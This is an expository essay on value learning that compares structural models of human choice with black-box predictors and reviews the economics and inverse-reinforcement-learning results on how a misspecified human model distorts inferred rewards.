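Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. According to Rawat and Rust, the tax has varied so little that past data can't show what a lower rate would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore built a model of how Danes own and trade cars, and estimated their preferences from their behaviour under the high tax. They then calculated how the whole car market would settle under other tax rates.

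Their model implies that Denmark could make most citizens better off, collect more total revenue from cars, and reduce carbon dioxide emissions by cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel. Rawat and Rust compare this kind of analysis to crash testing a policy on a computer before trying it on the public.

A neural network trained on Danish car purchases might forecast next year's sales better than this model. But its predictions for a tax half as high would depend on how its fitted function happened to behave far from any data. Its predictions also wouldn't show whether people would be better off.

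The structural model can answer both questions only because its builders made assumptions. Nobody has carried out the reform, so the three benefits come from a simulation. Attanasio (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, stresses that such results are only as valid as the model and the assumptions used to estimate its parameters. For instance, a modeller whose data contain no variation in a tax might assume that buyers respond to it as they do to any other part of the price, but the shoppers in Chetty, Looney and Kroft's sales-tax experiment did not respond that way.

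### Why good forecasts may not carry over

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made the best-known argument against judging policies with models that merely forecast well. He credited Marschak, among others, with anticipating it. The forecasting models of the time had the form

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy, $\varepsilon$ is random shocks and $\theta$ is a set of parameters estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put new values of $x$ into the equation and left $\theta$ alone.

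Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises how people decide, which depends partly on what they expect. A new policy gives them reason to expect something different. They will then decide differently, so $\theta$ will change along with $x$. This would be true even if economists had estimated the old $\theta$ perfectly.

One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Suppose a \$100 machine loses 15% of its value each year and borrowing costs 14%. Owning the machine for a year then costs \$29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of machines to \$90, now and in the future, which reduces the annual cost to \$26.10. But if the credit is only available this year, a company can buy the machine for \$90 and still have a machine worth \$85 at the end of the year. After \$12.60 of interest, the cost is \$17.60. The temporary credit saves the company about four times as much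 as the permanent one, so it gives a much stronger reason to buy now.

Leading estimates treated the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one, introducing it would have about 4.5 times the effect those estimates implied. Companies would also hold back investment in the years without a credit, hoping for its return. He expected more realistic assumptions about investment delays to reduce this figure, but the error is still large for a model that may have fitted past investment well.

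His most influential example concerns inflation. Suppose businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for higher demand for its own product. If they expect 2% inflation, and each percentage point above that raises output by half a percent, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%. Data from such years show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. A government that relied on it and kept inflation at 4% would get no lasting increase in output, because businesses would come to expect 4%.

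Models with this flaw forecast so well because, as Lucas pointed out, forecasters kept adjusting them. When a model's predictions had recently been too high, for example, they lowered its intercept. Frequent adjustment keeps short-term forecasts accurate while the underlying relationship drifts, but forecasters can't use it to predict the effects of a new policy.

The same is true of predictors that rely heavily on a person's recent choices, as Centaur seems to. After a change in circumstances, such a predictor may become accurate again within a few choices, so its average log loss barely rises. But a value learner deciding whether to make the change needs accurate predictions before making it.

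People may also adapt to the learner. Suppose the woman who eats crisps 73% of the time when they are at hand finds out that her pantry reorders whatever she eats. Each packet she eats now leads to another, which she values at −1.5 units. The effective gap in favour of crisps falls from +1 to −0.5, so she eats them 38% of the time. A learner with a plain Boltzmann model would conclude that she liked crisps less than before, although only her knowledge of the pantry had changed.

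Lucas's argument that structural models do better depends on two assumptions. The first is that people understand the new policy. If a government changes policy without warning or pattern, he thought nobody could predict the response, whatever model they used. The second is that something stays fixed when expectations change. In the inflation example, this was people's willingness to shift production from one period to another, which he expected to be reasonably stable but didn't test.

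### Ordering where nobody can see

In the crisps-and-fruit example, the temptation and self-image models fit the old data equally well but disagree about which food the woman prefers. The Cowles Commission, the research group to which Marschak belonged, described the general problem early on. In a statement quoted by the econometrician Keane, it said that passive observation can never distinguish between mathematically equivalent descriptions of the same data.

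An intervention can sometimes distinguish between the two models. Suppose the canteen lets her order a day ahead through an app, and nobody else sees what she orders. The temptation model predicts that she will order crisps 27% of the time, because the food isn't in front of her. If the self-image bonus for fruit depends on other people seeing the order, it disappears, and the self-image model predicts that she will order crisps 73% of the time, because only the preference for crisps that the model assumes is left.

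| Situation | Temptation model | Self-image model |
|---|---|---|
| Food at hand | 73% crisps | 73% crisps |
| Ordered ahead, seen by others | 27% crisps | 27% crisps |
| Ordered ahead, unseen | 27% crisps | 73% crisps |

If she chose fruit in seven of ten private orders and crisps in the other three, the odds would shift by a factor of 55 in favour of the temptation model. Over many private orders, the correct model would have a log loss of 0.58 and the other model 1.04, which is much worse than a coin toss.

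The test works only if the modeller specifies what the bonus in the self-image model depends on. She might want to look healthy to her colleagues, or she might want to think of herself as healthy, even when nobody is watching. If she wants to think of herself as healthy, the self-image model also predicts 27%, and the canteen needs a different test. The modeller had no reason to choose between these versions using the old data, because others could see every advance order.

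Even a clear result wouldn't prove that she prefers fruit, because she might prefer crisps and have a fixed habit of ordering fruit whenever she plans ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some explanation of this kind will fit her choices in any number of new situations. But the intervention can rule out a particular, psychologically plausible rival that held-out choices from the old conditions could never have ruled out.

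A black-box predictor trained on the old data would probably treat the private orders like any other advance orders and predict 27%. If that prediction were correct, the predictor would score as well as the temptation model, but we couldn't infer anything about her preference from it.

### When the structure itself shifts

The case for structural models depends on their parameters being more stable than the behaviour they explain. This is often plausible for utilities over short periods and small changes. But if the canteen stopped selling crisps for a year, the woman might lose her taste for them. Her true gap could move from −1 to −2. With the same temptation of 2, she would then choose crisps 50% of the time when they returned, instead of 73%.

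A shift in values also makes it harder to judge whether the intervention helped. Suppose someone prefers crisps to fruit by one unit before the ban, and fruit to crisps by one unit after it. Giving him fruit would make him worse off by his old values and better off by his new ones. A model could predict the shift perfectly and still not determine which values should count.

Other people's responses can also undermine invariance. Heckman describes a common assumption that a policy changes the cost of an option but not what anyone would get from it. This is reasonable for a small tuition cut. But a large national cut might produce so many graduates that their wages fall, which would change the gain each student weighs against the cost.

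Structural models have also failed in practice. According to Heckman, surveys in the 1980s found that some structural estimates of how taxes and wages affect people's willingness to work were absurd. Estimates of the effect of unions on wages varied with the method, and many were far too large to believe. Many economists gave up on such models and turned to experiments or to natural events that resemble experiments.

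A black-box model can learn the effects of interventions directly if its data contain enough of them. Rawat and Rust accept that when a policy has varied enough in the past, analysts can treat it as another input and make some kinds of forecast without estimating preferences. If Denmark had tried twenty different car taxes, a flexible model might predict the effect of a twenty-first quite well, but it still wouldn't measure whether car owners were better off.

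### Testing models on new groups of people

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested whether economic models or black boxes predict more reliably outside the data used to fit them. They collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 earlier papers. Each participant had stated a *certainty equivalent* for lotteries with two possible prizes, which is the sure amount of money they considered as good as the lottery.

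The economic models were expected utility and a version of prospect theory with four parameters. The black boxes were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which bases its predictions on similar lotteries in the training data. When the researchers trained and tested the models on the same group, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

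They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict, they divided each error by the lowest error any of their models could achieve when fitted to the new group itself. A score of 1 is therefore about as good as possible. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower.

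The black boxes had trouble with new lotteries rather than new people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had seen the same lotteries, all the models transferred about equally well, so the trouble didn't come from overfitting to the quirks of one group.

A random forest's predictions are averages of answers in the training data, so if the highest certainty equivalent in that data is \$20, it will never predict more than \$20. For an even chance of \$200 or \$100, it would still predict at most \$20, even though the worst outcome is \$100. Expected utility with a risk aversion of 0.5 gives \$146, whether or not the training data included lotteries with such large sums.

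This counts in favour of the economic models for a value learner, since acting on someone's behalf often means dealing with options they haven't faced before. But the black boxes were fairly basic, and in most of the tests they were trained on a single group. Their disadvantage shrank when they were trained on three groups, and a network trained on a wide range of lotteries might have none.

Good transfer doesn't show which model describes people's values, either. Expected utility and prospect theory both transferred better than the black boxes, but they can imply different answers about whether buying a given lottery ticket or insurance policy is a mistake.

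The test also does not cover every kind of change. Its forecasts for a new group rest on the assumption that the group comes from the same broad population of groups as the others. Andrews and colleagues say that behaviour before and after a policy change is unlikely to satisfy this assumption. Estimating how well a model predicts the effects of reforms would require a collection of past reforms, with data from before and after each one.

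### Checking a forecast against an experiment

Economists can also check structural forecasts against experiments on social programmes. In 1986, Robert LaLonde compared estimates from standard methods with the results of a randomised trial of job training. Many economists took his study to show that the methods couldn't reproduce the trial's results from ordinary data. Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that such comparisons often included models that didn't fit the data from before the programme. When they removed those models, the remaining models' estimates closely matched the trial's results.

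This supports the case for predictive fit. A good fit to the old data didn't guarantee a good forecast, but checking fit ruled out many bad forecasts.

Heckman reports that later studies of other experiments, including a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, reached similar results. Todd and Wolpin examined a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children attended school. The government had introduced it in randomly chosen villages first, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing villages with and without payments. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions without data from after the payments began, then compared its predictions of the programme's effects with the experimental results.

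None of the families in the fitted data had received a payment, so the model's predictions relied on differences in children's wages. When a child goes to school, the family gives up what the child could have earned. A payment for attendance offsets part of that loss, so parents' responses to wage differences can show how they would respond to the payment. The college example uses the same reasoning. The predictions broadly tracked the experimental results.

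The programme was already running when Todd and Wolpin did their work, so they tested their model on data they had set aside rather than forecasting the future. This is still a much harder test than holding out some choices at random, because the model had to predict behaviour under a policy missing from its data. Todd and Wolpin could use the experiment to check the model's predictions about schooling, but they could check its account of how much parents valued education compared with income only through the behaviour it implied.

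### How far behaviour determines what comes next

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that, in general, no amount of behavioural data makes structural assumptions unnecessary. The paper is about AI agents, but its argument applies to any agent that chooses what it believes will work best.

They give the observer considerable advantages. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer also sees the outcome of each action, including the utility it produces. The observer must then predict what the agent will do after someone changes the environment.

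Their example is a system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to do well. Some patients have healthy blood pressure and some don't. With five equally common types of patient, the data show the following:

| Patients | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Two types with healthy blood pressure | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Three types without it | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

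Now suppose all the patients take a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. The better treatment is unclear, although B looks like the obvious choice, because the data don't show how the three types who previously had unhealthy blood pressure would respond to either treatment after taking the drug. If the system predicts that B would work for two of these types and A for none, it predicts that B will succeed for four of the five types overall and A for one. If it instead predicts that A would work for all three and B for none, the totals are four for A and two for B, so it chooses A.

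Both sets of beliefs imply the same behaviour and outcomes before the second drug. An observer can therefore calculate only that B's expected success rate is somewhere between 40 percentage points below A's and 80 points above it.

The range narrows if the new situation was common in the old data. Write $P_A(\text{success, healthy})$ for the share of all patients who have healthy blood pressure and do well on A, and similarly for B. The observer can be sure that the system won't choose A if

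$$P_B(\text{success, healthy})>P_A(\text{success, healthy})+P(\text{not healthy})$$

The left side is the worst possible result for B after the intervention, and the right side is the best possible result for A. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. If 80% of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and the treatments worked as well for them as before, the left side would be 0.8 and the right side would be 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer would know that the system would choose B.

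This limit applies to structural models as much as to black boxes. When either makes a definite prediction where the data allow a range, the extra precision comes from its assumptions. Users of a structural model can at least see many of these assumptions and argue about them. A neural network's assumptions about unfamiliar situations depend on its design and training, and are much harder to inspect.

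A person is also harder to predict than the agent in the theorem, because people may hold false beliefs about familiar situations and may not choose the best option by their own standards. A value learner also has to infer the utility that each choice produced, which the observer in the theorem can see. Bellot and colleagues show that even that observer can't answer some questions, such as whether the agent believes that its own decisions are harmful or unfair.

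## Theorems on reward error under a wrong human model

No observation model of people will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values, every improvement in the study of human choice makes value learning more reliable. But if small errors can cause large ones, a nearly correct model may be no safer than a crude one. There are theorems that seem to support each possibility.

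### A tiny error that ruins the estimate

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a learner that picks the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the reward function, $\theta^*$ their true values and $\hat\theta$ the learner's estimate.

Their first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering or turning a dial. Take any observation model, any finite set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small. The theorem says that there is a possible person whose choice probabilities stay within that tolerance of the model's, in every situation and for every reward function, but whose true parameters are far from the estimate. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters. (That figure is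 a little too high. If the estimate falls in the middle of the range, no true value is more than half the range away, so the squared error can't exceed a quarter of the maximum. The construction does guarantee about a quarter.)

A thermostat shows how the construction works. Suppose people's preferred temperatures run from 15 to 25 degrees. According to the model, the settings they choose follow a bell curve around the preferred temperature, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The learner has a single record, a setting of 24 degrees, so it estimates a preference for 24. An adversary who has seen the record can now invent the following person:

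1. She prefers 16 degrees, and nearly all her settings follow the bell curve around 16.
2. She also has a peculiar attraction to 24. In a window one ten-thousandth of a degree wide around it, her probability density is 0.5 per degree, slightly above the peak of 0.4 at 16.
3. She lands in that window only once in 20,000 choices, so the divergence between her behaviour and the model is about 0.0016. A narrower window would make it smaller still.
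4. Since the density is highest at 24, the record counts as one that she was likely to produce, by the theorem's definition.

The squared error is 8², or 64, out of a possible 100.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and the example supports them. The woman behaves oddly only at the exact point where the learner has data, and she would almost never choose a setting of 24.001. Twenty more of her settings would almost certainly all be near 16 and would correct the estimate. The theorem still holds for the larger dataset only because the adversary may see that dataset first and then invent a different person. It does show that close choice probabilities alone can't guarantee a good estimate from every dataset.

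### A bound on the error

The second theorem is more encouraging. It requires the probability of each action to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. With one parameter, this means that a graph of the log probability of an action against $\theta$ curves downwards everywhere, with a second derivative of $-c$ or lower for some positive constant $c$. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

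$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D(\theta^*)$$

where the expectation is over datasets, and $D(\theta^*)$ is the average divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's when the model has the true reward. This is value-conditional accuracy, so halving it halves the bound.

The last step of the published proof treats an average as a divergence when it isn't one. With unlimited data, however, a short argument gives a stronger result, and only the model has to be log-concave. The divergence $D(\theta)$ then curves upwards at a rate of at least $c$, and the estimate $\hat\theta$ is its lowest point. Moving a distance $d$ from the lowest point raises the divergence by at least $cd^2/2$. Since $\theta^*$ is one of the points the learner could have moved to,

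$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\left[D(\theta^*)-D(\hat\theta)\right]$$

The subtracted term is predictive fit, which is all that a benchmark measures. If a model's fit improves but its value-conditional accuracy does not, the bound gets looser.

In the crisps example, the woman's true gap is −1. If the learner considers gaps between −1 and +1, the squared error is at most 4. Plain Boltzmann has a divergence of 0.139 at the true gap and 0.094 after fitting. With $c=0.197$, the bound on its squared error is 0.46, and the actual figure is 0.39. The self-image model has a divergence of 0.330 at the true gap and zero after fitting. Its $c$ is only 0.045, so its bound is 14.6, well above the maximum of 4, and its actual squared error reaches that maximum. The self-image model would score better on a benchmark because it fits the choices exactly, but the theorem doesn't justify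 choosing it.

### What the constant measures

In a Boltzmann choice between two options with $\beta=1$ and utility gap $\theta$, the second derivative of either option's log probability with respect to $\theta$ is $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option. If the person is equally likely to choose either option, this is −0.25, and the factor $2/c$ is 8. If they choose one option 99% of the time, the factor is about 200. The bound is weaker in the second case because someone who almost always makes the same choice reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. If the utility gap could be any size, no positive $c$ would work for every gap, so the theorem requires a limit on how strong preferences can be.

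Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the same kind of curvature as a measure of information. The more the curve bends in some direction, the fewer demonstrations a learner needs to estimate the reward in that direction. Where the curve is flat, no number of demonstrations will help, and potential shaping produces such flat directions. A positive $c$ therefore implies that the data can determine the reward under the model. Hong and colleagues also assume this separately, and call the assumption rather strong, so their bound applies only when the reward is already identifiable.

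Log-concavity can fail even when the reward is limited. As a rough test, Hong and colleagues suggest that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further shouldn't make the action attractive again. In their small grid example, the value of going up is the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If someone goes up most of the time, values of 1 and 9 explain this equally well, so a small error in the model could determine which one the learner picks. The logit model of risk aversion also fails the test. In Apesteguia and Ballester's example, the chance of taking a gamble falls until risk aversion reaches about 0.75 and then rises.

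In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call log-concavity a rather opaque condition and object that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues found in experiments that common biases behaved as the bound predicts, but they also warned that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophic mistakes that nobody notices.

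They derived two corollaries for specific biases. Both assume that the person plans with Boltzmann noise, as the model does, but gets one thing wrong. If the person has wrong beliefs about where actions lead, then

$$D(\theta^*)\le\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\Delta_P$ is the largest gap between the transition probabilities that the person believes and those in the model, summed over the possible next states. If the person is short-sighted, with a discount factor of $\gamma^*$ where the model has $\tilde\gamma$, then

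$$D(\theta^*)\le\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

In both cases, the divergence shrinks to zero as the bias does, but the bounds are too large to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, the second formula gives an upper bound of 300. The divergence of a model that guessed evenly among the five actions could never exceed 1.6.

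### Which deviations the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test. The learner sees the person's whole policy and finds a reward function that reproduces it exactly under the assumed model. The model is robust to a particular deviation from it if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires both reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

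The model reproduces the policy exactly in every case, so a predictive benchmark on the same task would reveal none of the failures that these theorems describe.

The results for three common models are below. In maximum causal entropy, a relative of Boltzmann rationality, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed model | Deviations that preserve the optimal policies | Deviations that preserve the whole ranking |
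|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong rationality constant only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

Boltzmann rationality does fairly well under the weaker standard because the learner takes the most frequent action to be the best. Suppose someone makes serious mistakes just as often as minor ones, contrary to the Boltzmann formula. The learner still identifies their best action, as long as it remains the most common. But it gets the rest of the ranking wrong because it infers how bad each mistake is from how rarely they make it.

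A learner that assumes perfect optimality treats every action the person takes as optimal, so even a rare slip makes it classify a bad action as one of the best. Neither model is robust to the behaviour of the woman with the crisps, because when the food is in front of her, she most often chooses the option she values less.

The 2023 paper treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so even a trivial difference counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper instead measures the distance between them. It removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, then rescales both reward functions to the same length and compares what is left. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order.

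By this measure, the Boltzmann model keeps the error small only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person with slightly different goals. Other deviations can cause large errors, and two of the results are especially discouraging:

- For any continuous model, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small change in choice probabilities can produce a distance as close to 1 as you like.
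- If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the model can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of the assumed transition probabilities. (Two reward functions at a distance of 0.5 point in directions 60 degrees apart.)

The result about discounting applies to any model that is invariant to potential shaping, which includes nearly all models with exponential discounting. It matters in practice because analysts often choose the discount factor by convention. Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic discounting has a similar problem.

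### A slightly wrong discount factor

The bonuses that potential shaping adds and then subtracts cancel at only one discount factor. At any other, they leave a remainder, which can be any size because the bonuses can be. The same thing happens whenever a large loss now nearly cancels a large gain later.

Suppose a worker can take a training course this month. The course takes 37 units of effort now and brings a benefit of 40 units next month, while skipping it is worth 0. A benefit next month contributes 0.95 times as much to her welfare as the same benefit this month, but she is slightly short-sighted and chooses as if the factor were 0.90. Her log odds of taking the course are −37 + 0.90 × 40 = −1, so she takes it 27% of the time.

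The learner assumes that she discounts at 0.95. To fit her choices, its inferred reward must also give log odds of −1. The inferred value of the course is therefore −1, however the reward is divided between effort and benefit, and the learner advises against it. The course is really worth −37 + 0.95 × 40 = +1, so the learner ranks her two options the wrong way round even though it predicts her choices perfectly.

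The table varies the size of the benefit and the discount factor in her choices. The learner assumes 0.95 in every row.

| Her discount factor | Effort | Later benefit | True value of the course | Inferred value | Divergence at the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −4.6 | 4 | −0.8 | −1 | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | −37 | 40 | +1 | −1 | 0.46 |
| 0.94 | −189 | 200 | +1 | −1 | 0.46 |
| 0.94 | −3.78 | 4 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.0002 |

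The error in the inferred value is always the later benefit times the error in the discount factor. Reducing the discount error from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore leaves the error in the inferred value unchanged if the benefit is five times as large. The arithmetic would be the same for a wrong belief about probabilities, such as thinking the course had a 90% chance of paying off when the real chance was 95%.

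The right discount factor for her welfare could also be 0.90, in which case only the learner is mistaken. Its mistake then cancels out in this task, because its advice matches what she does most often. But suppose the learner is given the benefit of 40, and so infers an effort of −39 instead of −37. If her employer then offers a benefit of 38 straight away, the course is worth +1 to her, but the learner calculates −1.

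### How both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues' theorem requires a model whose choice probabilities are close to the person's when it has the true reward. In the second and third rows of the table, the learner's model is far from meeting this requirement. Given the true effort and benefit, it predicts that the worker will take the course 73% of the time, but she takes it 27% of the time. A model can be very inaccurate even if its discount factor is correct to within 0.01. The corollary on short-sightedness accounts for this through $R_{\max}$, which grows with the benefit.

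If the learner knows the benefit and has to infer only the effort, the bound on the squared error is 4.7 in the second and third rows, where the actual error is 4, and 0.041 in the first row, where the actual error is 0.04. The error stays within the bound in all three rows, and close to it, so the optimistic theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's reversals.

In the fourth row, the two papers' measures of error differ sharply. The model's probabilities are almost exactly right and the squared error is only 0.0016, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the largest possible, because the inferred reward ranks the two options in reverse. Their measure rescales rewards, so it doesn't reflect how slight her preference is.

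Neither measure seems right for every purpose. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' measure puts a reward function far from its double, though both lead to the same decisions, and puts two tiny reward functions close together even if their rankings are opposite. On the other hand, the worker loses only 0.02 units from bad advice in the fourth row, which seems too little to justify the worst possible score. But these units are relative to the noise in her choices. If she chooses very erratically about things that matter to her, 0.02 units could be a serious loss, and her choices alone can't show whether it is.

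Hong and colleagues wanted to measure how well a policy performs when an agent plans it with the inferred reward. They concluded that no bound on this performance is possible without knowing where the agent will act, because some environments amplify even small differences between two reward functions. This puts them closer to the pessimists than their abstract suggests, since a value learner infers rewards in order to act in new situations.

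The two guarantees also differ in scope. Skalse and Abate's has to hold for every possible reward function, so a single counterexample defeats it, however strange, while the bound of Hong and colleagues concerns the reward the person actually has. Skalse and Abate accept that their negative results may fail if the learner can rule out some reward functions in advance. In the training example, if no later benefit is worth more than 4 units, a discount error of 0.05 changes the value of a course by at most 0.2, so the learner reverses only close decisions. This guarantee no longer applies if the learner wrongly rules out a larger benefit, such as one worth 40 units.

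### A guarantee for performance in new environments

Villin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by specifying the set of environments in advance. Their learner chooses which of these environments to watch an expert in. For example, a robotics laboratory might change the friction or weight of an object before asking for another demonstration. They measure success by the loss in the worst environment of the set when an agent plans with the inferred reward. If the expert fits the model, this loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

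An appendix covers the case where the expert deviates from the model but a single nearby reward function explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Up to a constant factor, the learner's loss is then at most the usual amount plus the expert's own loss under the true reward. More demonstrations reduce the first part but not the second. If the expert deviates only in the level of noise, the second part grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 20% error adds up to four times as much loss as a 10% error. In environments outside the set, the learner also incurs a loss from any features of the reward that the demonstrations couldn't reveal.

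This narrows the gap between the two earlier sets of results. The permitted deviations resemble those that Skalse and Abate found the Boltzmann model could tolerate, since in both cases the person must behave like someone with slightly different goals. But the guarantee covers performance, which Hong and colleagues couldn't bound.

Many human biases don't meet the condition. The short-sighted worker acts as if a benefit were worth about 5% less when it is a month away and about 10% less when it is two months away, so no single value for the benefit explains both exactly. The woman in the crisps example is a harder case, because her apparent preference reverses when she orders ahead. A modeller could make one reward function cover both situations by treating crisps eaten on the spot as a separate good, but that would count her temptation as one of her values. Even if this reward function were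 close enough to the true one for the theorem to apply, the theorem would guarantee only that an assistant serves her about as well as her own choices do, including her choice to eat the crisps.

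## Experiments on reward error under a wrong human model

The theorems don't establish how large the errors are for ordinary biases in ordinary tasks. Experimenters can measure an error only if they know the true reward, and with real people they usually don't. Asking people wouldn't solve this, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, because turning someone's statements into a reward requires an assumption about how those statements relate to what the person wants. If that assumption is wrong, the test will favour learners that make the same mistake. Experimenters also can't assign a real person a single bias, because people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered.

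Most researchers therefore simulate the person. They pick a reward and a bias, generate behaviour from them, and check how much of the reward a learner recovers. This shows how much a bias would affect the learner's estimate if people had it, but not whether people do have it. A few researchers instead give real people a goal or ask them questions with a correct answer.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

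A perfect planner can find the value of every state by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update:

$$V_{i+1}(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the estimated value of state $s$ after $i$ rounds. If the estimates start at zero, the first round includes only immediate rewards, and each later round adds rewards from one step further ahead. Chan and colleagues created eight biases by changing one part of the equation at a time.

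| Part changed | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Better actions are only more likely |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to a power $n$, then rescale |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Give more weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones |
| Reward | Distorted gains and losses | Compress large amounts and weight losses differently |
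| Sum of present and future | Peak-seeking | Value the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Impatience | Lower $\gamma$ |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Stop after $h$ rounds |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discount steeply at first, then gently |

For example, suppose an action has two possible outcomes, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Someone with an illusion of control of strength $n=2$ plans as if the first had a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

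Chan and colleagues first tested these biases on 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each carried one of four possible rewards, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner started by assigning equal probability to all 64, observed up to 30 moves, and updated the probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. Its score was the negative log of the final probability it assigned to the true reward. This log loss measures error about rewards, whereas the log loss in a choice benchmark measures error about choices. A learner that ignored the data would score log 64, or 4.16.

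### Worse than not looking

When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality but the simulated person had some other bias, the learner could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

For example, suppose a prize worth 1 is two steps away and another prize is six steps away. The learner initially assigns equal probability to the distant prize being worth 0, 1, 2 or 4. It is worth 4, but the person looks only four steps ahead, so she takes the near prize every time. The learner models her as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$ and no discounting, which implies that someone who could have had 4 would choose 1 only 5% of the time. After five such choices, the probability it assigns to the true value has fallen from 25% to about one in a million. A learner that correctly modeled how far ahead she looks would have stayed at 25%, because her choices don't depend on the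 value of a prize she doesn't consider.

Predictive fit may not reveal this. Chan and colleagues' default Boltzmann model had $\beta=10$. Under the hypothesis that the distant prize is worthless, that model assigns her actual choice a probability of more than 99.99%, so it would do extremely well on a benchmark.

In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that assumed the wrong type of short-sightedness also did better than the Boltzmann learner. This held when the person planned over a short horizon and the learner assumed a low discount factor, and when the two were reversed.

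This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about slightly wrong discount factors, which covers every possible reward function. Chan and colleagues averaged over 64 reward functions of limited size, so their result is a better guide to typical errors if real rewards resemble the ones they sampled.

### What a known bias reveals

Contrary to their expectations, Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knew the exact bias could often infer more about rewards from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. Every bias except distorted gains and losses had at least one strength that led to better inference than perfect rationality did, given enough moves to watch.

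One of their examples uses a 5 × 5 grid with holes in the ice and two rewards. A rational person detours around a hole to reach the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. The learner therefore can't infer the smaller reward's value from her route. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulator where a car had to merge into traffic. There were four candidate rewards, so a learner that ignored the data would score log 4, or 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, and the learner scored 1.38. It scored 0.82 with drivers who planned five steps ahead and 0.69 with those who planned three. These short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference.

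Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But they acknowledge that the robot needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it. Nobody has such a model for real people. Without knowing that the drivers planned only a short way ahead, a learner that saw them swerve off the road might conclude that they liked driving there.

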